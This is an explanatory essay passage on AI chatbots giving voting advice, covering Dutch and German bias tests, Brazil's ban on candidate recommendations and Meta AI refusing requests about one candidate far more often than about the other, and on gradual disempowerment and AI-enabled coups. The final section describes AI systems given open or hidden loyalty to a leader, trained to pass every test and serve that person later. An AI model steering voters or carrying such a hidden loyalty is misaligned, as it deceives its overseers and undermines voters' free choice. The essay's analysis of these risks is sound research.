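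The test was easier than real use in one way, because few voters type out their position on 30 issues before asking for advice. It was also stricter, because the headline figures count only the party that came first, while a real user can ask about the top three.

### Why people can check the older tools

StemWijzer and Kieskompas each show users about 30 fixed statements. The makers record every party's positions beforehand, and the tools compare them with the user's answers using a fixed rule. StemWijzer mainly counts agreements. Kieskompas uses degrees of agreement and places the user and the parties on a political map. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is based on StemWijzer and works in much the same way.

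The rule matters, as a small invented example shows. A user and two parties rate three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree):

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Exact matches | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 4 | 4 | 2 | | |
| Party A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Party B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Party A wins if the tool counts exact matches, and Party B wins if it adds up the distances. Without the third statement, A would win under both rules. So the people who pick the statements and the rule can change which party the tool recommends, and a tool that millions use can push many voters the same way.

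But anyone can redo this calculation. If the tool has A's position on statement 3 wrong, the party can point to the page in its manifesto and ask for a correction. A journalist can enter the same answers twice and expect the same result. Nobody outside the company can check a chatbot's advice this way, and its answer may also change if the user rewords the question.

The older tools have other weaknesses. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand a statement end up clicking at random. Utrecht University reminds voters that politics is also about trust, people and ideology, none of which fits easily into 30 statements. The tools also score popular promises that a party has no plan to keep.

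### How two parties collect everyone else's voters

Chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV to most right-wing conservative ones, a pattern the authority calls a vacuum cleaner effect. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thought that a chatbot picks a party that fits the user's end of the spectrum and "seems like a safe choice". A chatbot may also fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues.

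A slight preference is enough to cause this. Suppose a model can identify a left-wing profile but not which of three left-wing parties fits it best. Its training text mentions one of them a bit more often, so it gives that party a probability of 40 percent and the others 30 percent each. If it always names the most likely party, it will recommend that same party to every left-wing voter.

IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, an account of a test by the broadcaster BNR, points out that large parties have an advantage here because people write more about them online. In that test, ChatGPT recommended D66 on the ground that the party had recently been in government. That is a defensible reason to vote for a party, but it favours parties that have already held power, as would outdated information.

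Prominence can't explain everything, though. JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, came up surprisingly often in the authority's test.

The chatbots' own political leanings don't explain the pattern well either. Leiden University (2023) described a student's test in which ChatGPT filled in StemWijzer. Its answers were closest to the SP, DENK and D66, and furthest from the right-wing parties JA21, BBB and FVD. *Large Means Left* (2025) found a consistent bias across language models that grew with their size. If chatbots recommended the parties they agreed with, DENK should have done well in 2025 and the PVV badly. The models had changed by then, but the two tests also measure different things, since a model may answer a questionnaire like a left-wing voter and still recommend the PVV to every conservative.

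Chatbots seem to be weakest at matching voters with parties. According to Tech Policy Press, research so far suggests that they are fairly reliable about parties' positions but inconsistent at connecting positions to ideologies. A user who checks a few facts and finds them correct might therefore trust a bad recommendation.

### Could anyone tell if it were deliberate?

The authority said the chatbots were not deliberately biased and called the faults "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate" (The Jakarta Post, 2025). This is probably right, because three American companies and a French one had no obvious reason to promote the same two parties. Someone rigging an election would also be unlikely to help both Wilders and his main opponents on the left.

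Still, the authority inferred this from the answers. Van der Burgt said that his agency, the public and journalists could not work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer. The inference would also be much weaker for a single chatbot that mildly favoured one party.

A company that wanted to help a large governing party could order its chatbot to recommend that party, but an employee might leak the order. It could instead tell the chatbot to prefer experienced parties when several fit, which looks like a sensible default and might have nearly the same effect. Another company's chatbot might have learned the same preference from its training data, and the two could give identical answers to all 1,500 profiles. An auditor would need the instructions, the training records, earlier versions of the model and probably the staff's messages to tell the deliberate bias from the accidental one.

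The effect on a misdirected CDA voter is the same whether or not the company intended it. A regulator can check a chatbot for bias by repeating the Dutch test with the same number of voter profiles for each party, without having to prove intent. Before the results were published in October 2025, the makers of these chatbots could say they had not known about the bias. A company that has since seen the figures and leaves the bias in place does so deliberately.

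### Tests with newer models

The Dutch authority returned to the subject before the municipal elections of March 2026. It warned that chatbots ignore local parties, according to a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page. The most detailed account, *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, deserves some caution because it comes from Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email. *The Blind Spot in the Booth* reports that the authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, and that fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations named a specific local party. Local parties had won about a third of the vote in the previous municipal elections.

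Small developers had meanwhile built voting aids with language models. Local media reported that one recommended parties that were not standing. Another, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its maker took it offline. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that such tools remain unreliable even with very strict instructions, as recorded in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026).

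Researchers in Denmark found that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). They considered chatbots unsuitable for election advice.

A German test had more favourable results. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked it to recommend a party to each. For most of them, following the advice would have improved the match between their views and their party's.

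The best argument for asking a chatbot is that many people vote out of habit or because they like a candidate, so even a crude adviser can bring their votes closer to their policy views. The Dutch authority compared the advice with a perfect answer rather than with how people actually vote. Still, voters who followed the advice might not be better off, since they may have had good reasons for ignoring policy.

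The tilt remained, however. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini with a standard model that measures how far a voter is from each party on each issue and gives more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as that model did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with roots in the socialist left. Advice can thus help the average voter while taking votes from particular parties at every election.

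### How many voters ask

About one in ten Dutch citizens say they are likely to ask AI for voting advice, according to a survey by the research programme AlgoSoc. The share is 17.2 percent among people aged 18 to 34, 8.4 percent among those aged 35 to 54, and 5.9 percent among those 55 and older (University of Amsterdam, 2025). In Britain, 13 percent of the public say they talk to chatbots to form political opinions, according to a poll by the communications firm MHP cited in *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026). These figures don't measure how many people follow the advice.

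In an invented example, 12 percent of voters would choose a certain party, a tenth of them ask a chatbot, and a quarter of those follow a recommendation to vote for another party. The party loses 0.3 percentage points. Each of the 150 seats in the Dutch parliament requires about 0.67 percentage points of the vote, so the loss is a little less than half a seat. If 17 percent ask, which is the share among young voters, and half of those follow the recommendation, the party loses about a seat and a half.

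The results of the 29 October 2025 election showed no sign of a chatbot effect. D66 narrowly won the most votes, while the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats. The CDA, which the chatbots had almost never put first, rose from 5 seats to 18. Some voters may well have followed bad advice, but other influences were much stronger.

### Refusing, explaining or regulating

The Dutch authority asked the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Van der Burgt compared this with the way chatbots already refuse to help people build weapons. Microsoft's Copilot refused to give voting advice in BNR's test, but the authority found that the safeguards companies had announced often failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that when the Los Angeles voter sent Claude a photo of her ballot, it first declined to say whom she should choose, but advised her to support Karen Bass when she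 tried again.

A chatbot can also explain politics without picking a party. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop one that explains difficult terms in the statements of Dutch voting tools, using answers researchers wrote in advance. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched for the German election of February 2025, uses generative AI but relies on party manifestos. It is supposed to tell users when a manifesto does not cover their question. Schimpf admits that a determined user can still push it into a biased answer. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards, so chatbots that refused every political question would deprive such voters of these benefits.

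The authority also wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the European AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. In March 2026 Heerma told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. He had talked to the chatbot companies and was considering whether the state should have a role. The state had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral. That position has some merit, because a government that decides which advice is acceptable is itself competing in the election. Brazil has nevertheless banned chatbots from recommending candidates.

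## Brazil's ban on chatbots that recommend candidates

On 2 March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously banned AI companies from letting their chatbots recommend candidates, even to users who ask. The ban came seven months before elections for president, governors and legislators. According to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026), the court wanted to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' free choice. Chatbots kept ranking candidates for months after the ban, and the court seems not to have fined anyone for it.

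Brazil has had judges run its elections since 1932, because politicians had an interest in the results. The electoral court has seven members: three Supreme Court justices, two judges from another high court and two lawyers appointed by the president. According to Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, they write the detailed rules for each election and settle the disputes that follow.

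### What the rule says

The ban is a new paragraph in the court's rules on election advertising. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) addresses internet "application providers" that offer AI systems or equivalent technology. In translation, these companies may not do the following, "even if requested by the user":

- "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties
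- "issue opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote" or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly"

The rule binds companies, so voters can still ask a chatbot for a recommendation without breaking it, and they can still recommend candidates to each other. If a voter runs a downloaded model on a laptop, it is hard to see whom the court could hold responsible for the answers.

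The paragraph sets no penalty. Fernando Neisser, a lawyer and member of Brazil's academy of electoral law, told Courthouse News that the court's resolutions can explain how to apply a law but cannot create new penalties or offences. A judge can still order a company to stop and fine it for each day it disobeys. Another election lawyer, Diogo Rais, thought the court could use such orders and fines against chatbot companies, but the rules do not set the amount in advance and the company could challenge it. A company may therefore face no fine for a forbidden answer until a judge has issued an order.

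Related rules require campaigns to say when they have used AI to make or alter images or sound, and which technology they used. The federal prosecutors' office, the MPF, says the ban on deepfakes covers the face or voice of any living, dead or fictional person if the purpose is to help or harm a candidate. TSE (2026) applied that ban to a candidate whose video made Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appear to support him. The judges did not require proof that the video could mislead voters.

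From 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or statements, even if the content is labeled. If it is too hard for a complainant to prove that someone used AI illegally, the judge can require the accused to show how they made the material.

### What chatbots answered after the ban

Weeks after the rule took effect, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" were. All three ranked politicians, according to AFP's April report, published in The Star as *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT concluded that Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema were "technically" the best options. Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, had already ruled out running for president.

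President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth on the lists. The chatbots listed his "vast experience" as a strength and his "advanced age" as a weakness. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the son of a former president, ranked last or did not appear.

OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT "not to favour candidates" and keeps improving its models. Google said Gemini's answers depend on what users ask and may differ from the company's views. The Brazilian rule applies even when a user asks for a ranking, so the user's request is no defence. AFP could not reach X, which offers Grok.

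A larger test suggests that the ban had little effect in its first months. The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro put the same kinds of question to seven chatbots in March, before the resolution came out, and again in May. Most of the questions asked for the best candidate, either in general or on a subject such as crime or health. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates:

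| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| **Average** | **66%** | **78%** |

Meta AI accounts for the whole increase in the average. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. ITS Rio notes that Meta had switched to a new model in April, which may explain why its chatbot no longer blocked political questions. The test was also small, with only about eleven questions on candidates, so a single answer moves a chatbot's score by about nine percentage points.

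The figures overstate how often chatbots told people how to vote, because the researchers counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking. In May, for example, Claude declined to name the best candidate, then listed the main contenders with their poll results, a much milder response than ChatGPT's advice to AFP.

Bahia Notícias later reported in *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* that the main chatbots were still breaking the rule. In August, Lopes (2026) described in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* a study by the campaign group Eko in which chatbots got facts about the election wrong and sometimes suggested candidates. Nascimento (2026) argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil had the rule it needed but lacked public tests to check whether chatbots obeyed it.

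### Three requests

To run such a test, somebody has to decide which answers break the rule. ITS Rio found the four verbs "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" unclear, and no settled case law explained them. Three requests a voter might make show how much is open to interpretation.

If a user asks "Who should I vote for?", the rule clearly forbids the chatbot to name a candidate. The chatbot may explain how to compare candidates or say where to find their programmes.

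**"Which candidate is closest to my views on taxes?"** This question is harder because the voter has supplied the standard. If she wants a lower income tax and only one candidate promises it, the answer is close to a plain fact. But the chatbot would still have to put one candidate first, and the resolution, read literally, forbids that because it makes no exception for rankings based on the user's own criteria.

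The ban would then also forbid a version of the Dutch tool StemWijzer that ran on a language model. It is unclear whether "equivalent technology" covers the fixed formula that StemWijzer actually uses. If a voter asks about taxes, the safest course for a chatbot is to set out every candidate's tax plans in the same format. If she then asks which plan best fits what she has just said, the chatbot can't tell her, even though she could work it out herself.

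**"Summarise both programmes."** The rule allows this, as long as the summary does not favour anyone indirectly. An invented example shows how it could. Candidates A and B each make ten promises, of which most voters like six and dislike four. The chatbot has room for five promises per candidate:

| | Popular promises in the summary | Unpopular promises in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 4 | 1 |
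| Candidate B | 2 | 3 |

The chatbot has steered the voter without recommending anybody. Every sentence in its answer is true and both candidates get the same space, but A looks far more attractive even though the full programmes are equally popular.

A chatbot can decline to pick a candidate and still give a slanted answer. In March, ITS Rio asked Claude who would be best on crime. Claude said there was no objective answer and summarised the candidates' plans. It quoted one right-wing candidate's promise that criminals would go to jail or leave Brazil, but when it described Lula's proposals, it added that Congress might resist the plan and that it might not win him votes. That difference favoured the right-wing candidate, though the same answer later criticised hard-line policing, which tilted it the other way.

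The choice of sources can also skew an answer. In May, Perplexity listed four polls that had Lula ahead in the first round, but put the betting site Polymarket, whose odds favoured Bolsonaro, at the top of the table.

It would be hard to call any one of these answers illegal favouritism. A regulator could learn more by collecting hundreds of summaries, as the Dutch authority did with voting advice, and comparing how they treat each candidate. It could also swap the names on two programmes to see whether the chatbot's criticisms depend on the policies or the names.

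### The companies' plans and the October vote

On 27 July, TSE (2026) ordered providers with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to explain how they would comply with the election rules. Under the order, a company's own word does not count as proof, and the court can require a technical audit. Eleven platforms had filed plans by early September, according to *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026).

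OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) describes several safeguards rather than a single filter for elections. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to take political sides or steer users through selective emphasis or omission, the main risk with summaries. Automated systems look for misuse, and users can report answers, which staff may review. The company concedes that the same question can produce different answers and that its measures do not remove every risk.

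The plan also leaves a gap for apps that outside companies run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that those companies are responsible for any candidate rankings or voting advice their apps display. A voter would see that advice in the same window as ChatGPT's own answers.

The authorities were still working out how to apply the rules as the vote approached. In early September, prosecutors investigating technology companies asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms (Jornal de Brasília, *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, 2026). Less than a week before the first round on 4 October, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) described a project that had found new interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them.

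The clearest case of unequal treatment by a chatbot involved images made by Meta AI. Lula's campaign told the court that on 13 October, before the 25 October runoff between Lula and Bolsonaro, Meta AI had refused to make images favourable to Lula but had produced advertising for Bolsonaro. Meta blamed an isolated fault, which it said it had fixed.

Two days after those tests, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to treat requests about both candidates alike or pay R$500,000 a day. He saw no proof that any unequal treatment was deliberate, according to *TSE proíbe Meta de restringir conteúdos de Lula e Flávio* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. iG's *Eleições* (2026) reports that a majority of the court supported the order. On 23 October, another judge gave X and Meta 24 hours to explain how they use AI and distribute content, according to Mendes's *X e Meta têm 24h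 para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento* (2026).

Meta's own data later showed that Meta AI had refused 24.7 percent of requests about one candidate and 98.1 percent of those about the other before the correction, according to Bellizze's opinion in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). A chatbot can therefore also favour a candidate by refusing requests about a rival more often. The opinion's summary does not specify which rate applied to which candidate.

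After the runoff, Bellizze voted to fine Meta R$7.5 million for carrying out some of the court's 17 orders late or only in part. The orders also covered advertisements, fake accounts and the reach of posts. Meta had sent some information in a foreign language, as aggregate data or as general assurances. The fine was unrelated to voting advice and did not depend on whether Meta meant to help a candidate.

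Bellizze's opinion is the closest thing to a post-election assessment by the court. He wrote that platforms influence how voters decide through systems that are hard to inspect, and that protecting voters requires effective audits. His own case had no audit because the fast procedure for election complaints does not allow expert investigation. He had to judge Meta's compliance from the documents in the file, many of them from Meta.

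### Is the ban worth having?

The ban takes useful help away from some voters. In the German test of Gemini, following the chatbot's advice would have brought most people's votes closer to their policy views, but Brazil forbids chatbots to give such advice. Cautious companies may also make their chatbots refuse more requests than the ban requires. Supporters can reply that voters are still allowed to ask for facts and comparisons. The share of answers that referred to official sources rose from 12 to 30 percent between March and May, according to ITS Rio. *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações sobre eleições* (Peduzzi, 2026) reports that the court also launched ChatVote, an AI assistant that answers questions about the election.

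A more serious worry is that the ban restricts free expression, since newspaper columnists may tell their readers how to vote and nobody has to consult a chatbot. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, wrote that it was not meant to threaten or punish anyone taking part in the election. The resolution expressly permits leafleting in streets and squares and spontaneous political statements at universities.

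A better defence of the ban is that a chatbot can privately recommend the same candidate to millions of people, whereas a columnist writes for readers who know his opinions. Brazilian law already bars radio and television stations from giving one candidate privileged treatment during a campaign, and a popular chatbot seems closer to a broadcaster than to a columnist.

Unelected judges wrote the chatbot rule. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio, told Courthouse News that regulating AI in campaigns was "largely uncharted territory" because no clear law covered it. Justice Dias Toffoli replied that the law lets the court adjust technical rules faster than the legislature could (TSE, July 2026). Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, saw improvements on the court's first draft but also doubtful points and gaps.

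Another objection is that the ban removes visible influence but leaves hidden influence in place. Someone who reads that Zema is the best option knows that the chatbot has taken a side. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that voters probably assume chatbots are neutral and so read their answers less critically. The objection is a good reason to test summaries but a weak reason to allow recommendations, because open persuasion changed opinions far more than hidden remarks did in the eight-week American experiment.

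Enforcement against foreign companies went better than some experts had expected. In March a researcher at ITS Rio said it was very hard to make foreign platforms obey Brazilian rules, and that a company could hardly build a separate model for one election. Neisser doubted that the court would have a working relationship with OpenAI in time. But OpenAI filed a plan of more than 70 pages in August, and Meta answered the court's orders, though late and incompletely. The court had more trouble checking what the companies told it.

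Lula's campaign, which had an election to win, presented the tests of Meta AI to the court. If rulers faced no rival, nobody would have the same reason to look for such a fault, or the same chance of getting a judge to act on it.

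## Two scenarios for a state that no longer needs its citizens

A government that loses an election usually leaves because it expects trouble if it stays. Officials may stop obeying it, workers may strike, and soldiers may refuse to act against crowds. Two arguments from 2025 describe how AI could remove that threat. In the slow scenario, machines take over the work that makes citizens valuable to the state, and elections continue but matter less. In the fast scenario, a small group uses AI systems instead of the people a coup normally needs to seize power. Neither has happened, and no state can yet do without its workers or soldiers.

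### What citizens can withhold

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army would not fight them, but senior officials refused to work for Kapp, the central bank refused him money and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up within days.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base the slow scenario on this kind of dependence. They argue that people keep the state roughly in line with their interests both explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because the state needs their work. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

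| What the state needs | What people can do with it | What full automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Strike, or produce less | Most revenue comes from companies that run AI |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or change sides | Machines obey whoever controls them |
| Officials and judges | Delay, object or rule against the government | AI drafts, applies and interprets the law |
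| Everyday compliance | Disobey in numbers too large to punish | Surveillance finds and stops protests early |

Needing their citizens has also pushed states to treat them better. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law for their own reasons and became democracies about two generations later.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of which depend on people's work. Its leaders have lost an election but would gain 20 units a year by staying in office anyway. If half the workers strike, revenue falls by 40 units, so the leaders are better off leaving. But if AI companies supply most of the revenue and only 20 units depend on people's work, the same strike costs 10 units, and the leaders are better off staying. A strike this size stops deterring them once fewer than 40 units depend on people's work,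 so citizens could lose the threat of a strike long before the last job disappears.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments will want AI because rival states have it, because it costs less than officials, and because it doesn't take bribes or build a power base. The results may look good for years, with less crime and better services. Parliament would still vote, but its members would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elected politicians could then have little more influence than their voters. The Emirati plan to run half of government on AI agents would be a step in this direction, although voters there already have no power over the government.

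### How economy, culture and state could weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state influence each other whether or not the influence is good for people, so the other parts of society won't necessarily correct a state that stops responding to its citizens. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

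The process might start when companies replace workers with AI and earn higher profits. They spend some of the profits on lobbying against limits on automation and on making such limits look backward. Looser rules allow more companies to replace workers. The state now collects more tax from these companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to listen to the companies. Workers have less money to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

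Culture changes too. Until now an idea needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without people, so such an ideology could survive. If people also get their news, advice and company from AI, they may find it harder to notice what they are losing or to organise against it.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend for money on a state that no longer needs them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state helps only if nobody is manipulating them.

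The scenario depends on how strong these links are, which nobody has measured. Suppose automation reduces citizens' influence by one point, and each loss causes a further loss half as large. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds two points. If each loss instead causes one 1.1 times as large, the losses grow until citizens have little influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect links in the harmful direction, but these reasons are consistent with both cases. Some evidence suggests that one of the links is weak, since most of the persuasion that chatbots achieved in experiments faded within months.

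Later papers have extended the argument and criticised it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) locates the cause inside institutions. It argues that they treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and sensibly try to remove it, until people have votes and formal authority but no power. The paper rejects the usual remedies, such as better ways to contest decisions, on the grounds that contesting them will become impossible. This prediction seems too strong. Robodebt removed human checks for much the same reason, and a court case still ended it, though after more than four years.

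*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind such gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption can reasonably be questioned, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, sabotage or a government elected to stop the data centres, and any of these might interrupt AI's progress.

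### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They write that powerful organisations look after ordinary people both because people earn them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools, because educated citizens earn more. If AI does the work, the government loses that gain and its reason to pay for the schools.

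Drago and Laine compare this with states that depend on oil or minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. They expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to prepare for a different economy, and because oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army.

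Drago and Laine also say the curse has begun when other countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

Norway is the best-known counterexample to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its citizens are among the happiest and best off in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can break the curse, but that few countries have them and nobody can build them quickly.

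Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ from each other even more, although neither is a democracy. From 1995 to 2014 both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by arguing that rulers who fear a credible threat of revolt provide welfare to keep the peace. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a state with AI surveillance and armed drones.

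### What research on oil and democracy has found

The most encouraging test of the oil analogy comes from countries whose oil production declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy spread in much of the world during part of this period, so the paper also compared each country with the general trend among oil producers. After 15 years, the countries scored about 9 percentage points higher on an index of electoral democracy than that trend predicted.

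The order of events fits the theory. Government revenue started to fall a year after the peak. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive over the next six or seven years. The rise in democracy also seemed larger in countries with more oil, though with so few countries this could be chance.

Other researchers think the curse is mostly an illusion. Countries with a lot of oil may be undemocratic for older reasons, such as their colonial history, in which case comparing countries would make oil look like the cause. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over long periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of their tests resources seemed to help democracy.

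The studies may disagree partly because of the periods they cover. Foreign companies took much of the oil money until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry. Andersen and colleagues found a clear effect only in countries whose production peaked after 1980. A long historical study might miss an effect that began so late. If this explanation is right, the danger from AI may also depend on whether the government itself receives the money.

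The quality of institutions seems to matter too. Masi and Ricciuti found in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that the effect of a discovery differs from country to country. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) tested this in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* using Brazilian towns, which get a share of offshore oil money under a fixed formula based on their location, their population and the oil price. Local politicians can't influence any of these, so the money is distributed almost at random, which makes this an unusually good test.

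Across about 950 municipalities, the windfalls helped incumbents win re-election, especially where institutions were weak. Mayors there hired more people, spent more on administration and campaigns, and got more voters to the polls. This is close to the danger Przeworski's coin toss illustrates, because the elections went ahead but the opposition had a smaller chance of winning the next one.

If AI gives governments money that does not depend on citizens, the research suggests it can entrench rulers, especially where courts, auditors and legislatures are too weak to stop them. There is much less evidence that such money destroys established democracies, and Bhavnani and colleagues cite several studies that found no political effect in democracies. This is somewhat reassuring for the United States and Europe, but less so for countries that are already autocracies.

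None of these studies can test the most frightening part of the argument, the possibility of a state that needs neither taxpayers nor human soldiers. Such a state would have no precedent. Oil gave governments money, but they still had to hire soldiers, so we can't learn much about it from Norway's success or Equatorial Guinea's failure.

### Why labour's share of income proves little

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much of the economy still depends on people. The obvious measure is labour's share of national income, which they estimate has been around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. Another common measure, employee pay and benefits as a share of American gross domestic income, is now only about half.

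Only the 60 percent figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, so the two figures don't show a fall of ten percentage points.

Labour's share of income had also been falling since about 2000, well before chatbots, and economists have blamed trade, the market power of large companies and changes in measurement. The share can fall even while workers get richer. If wages rise from 50 to 52 and total income rises from 100 to 105, labour's share drops from 50 percent to about 49.5. A boom in profits from chips and data centres could cause that drop even if AI replaced no workers.

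A very low share of national income going to workers need not weaken elections. Ireland's elections remain free and competitive, although employees there receive less than a third of GDP. The share is low because foreign companies book large profits in the country. Taxes on companies provide more than a fifth of Irish revenue, so by the test in *The Intelligence Curse* Ireland should be well on the way to the curse. Political changes would be a better sign of trouble, such as strikes that no longer win anything, or officials who still obey a government that ignores a court.

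### A coup without soldiers

The slow scenario could take decades. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster one, in which a few people deliberately seize power using AI that obeys them rather than rebelling. Davidson is a researcher at the Forethought Institute, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

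Coups are hard because they need many helpers. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Crowds blocked the troops, many soldiers acted half-heartedly, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who did little.

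Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. In a real coup, commanders watch one another and tend to join whoever seems to be winning, so the odds may be better or worse. But if one AI system controlled all 20 units, the plotters would need only that system to obey, and it would not warn a journalist as a commander might.

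The paper identifies three things that would make such a coup easier. The first is loyalty to leaders that they openly build into AI systems. A president could order that military AI always obey the president, and present this as ordinary respect for the chain of command. In many countries, human soldiers swear an oath to the constitution or the law and can refuse an illegal order, but a machine would refuse only if somebody had designed it to.

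An AI system's loyalty can also be hidden. A senior person at an AI company could have a system trained to behave normally in every test but serve that person when it matters. The government might then buy the system for its army or ministries without knowing whom it serves. If AI systems help to build their successors, one with a hidden loyalty could pass it on.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the best AI. A small group that controlled a much stronger system than anyone else's could use it to plan, break into computers, design weapons and influence opinion. The group would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that never leaks its plans. Its members might already hold public office, or they might run the company that built the system.

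One objection is that democracies have many rival centres of power. The United States has courts, a Congress, fifty state governments, a free press and several AI companies with models of similar strength. Someone who controlled one ministry would still face all these rivals. Davidson and colleagues agree that rivals can keep each other in check, and their proposals try to preserve this. But they worry that the rivals might not have comparable AI when they needed it, or might all have bought their AI from the same supplier. The second possibility is plausible, since governments often standardise their software.

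The coup scenario requires automating only the army, the police and a few key offices, not the whole economy. But holding a country requires physical force in thousands of places. That would take large numbers of reliable robots and drones, along with people to supply and repair them. Until armies depend on such machines, the more realistic danger is probably an elected leader who uses AI to get around reluctant officials step by step.

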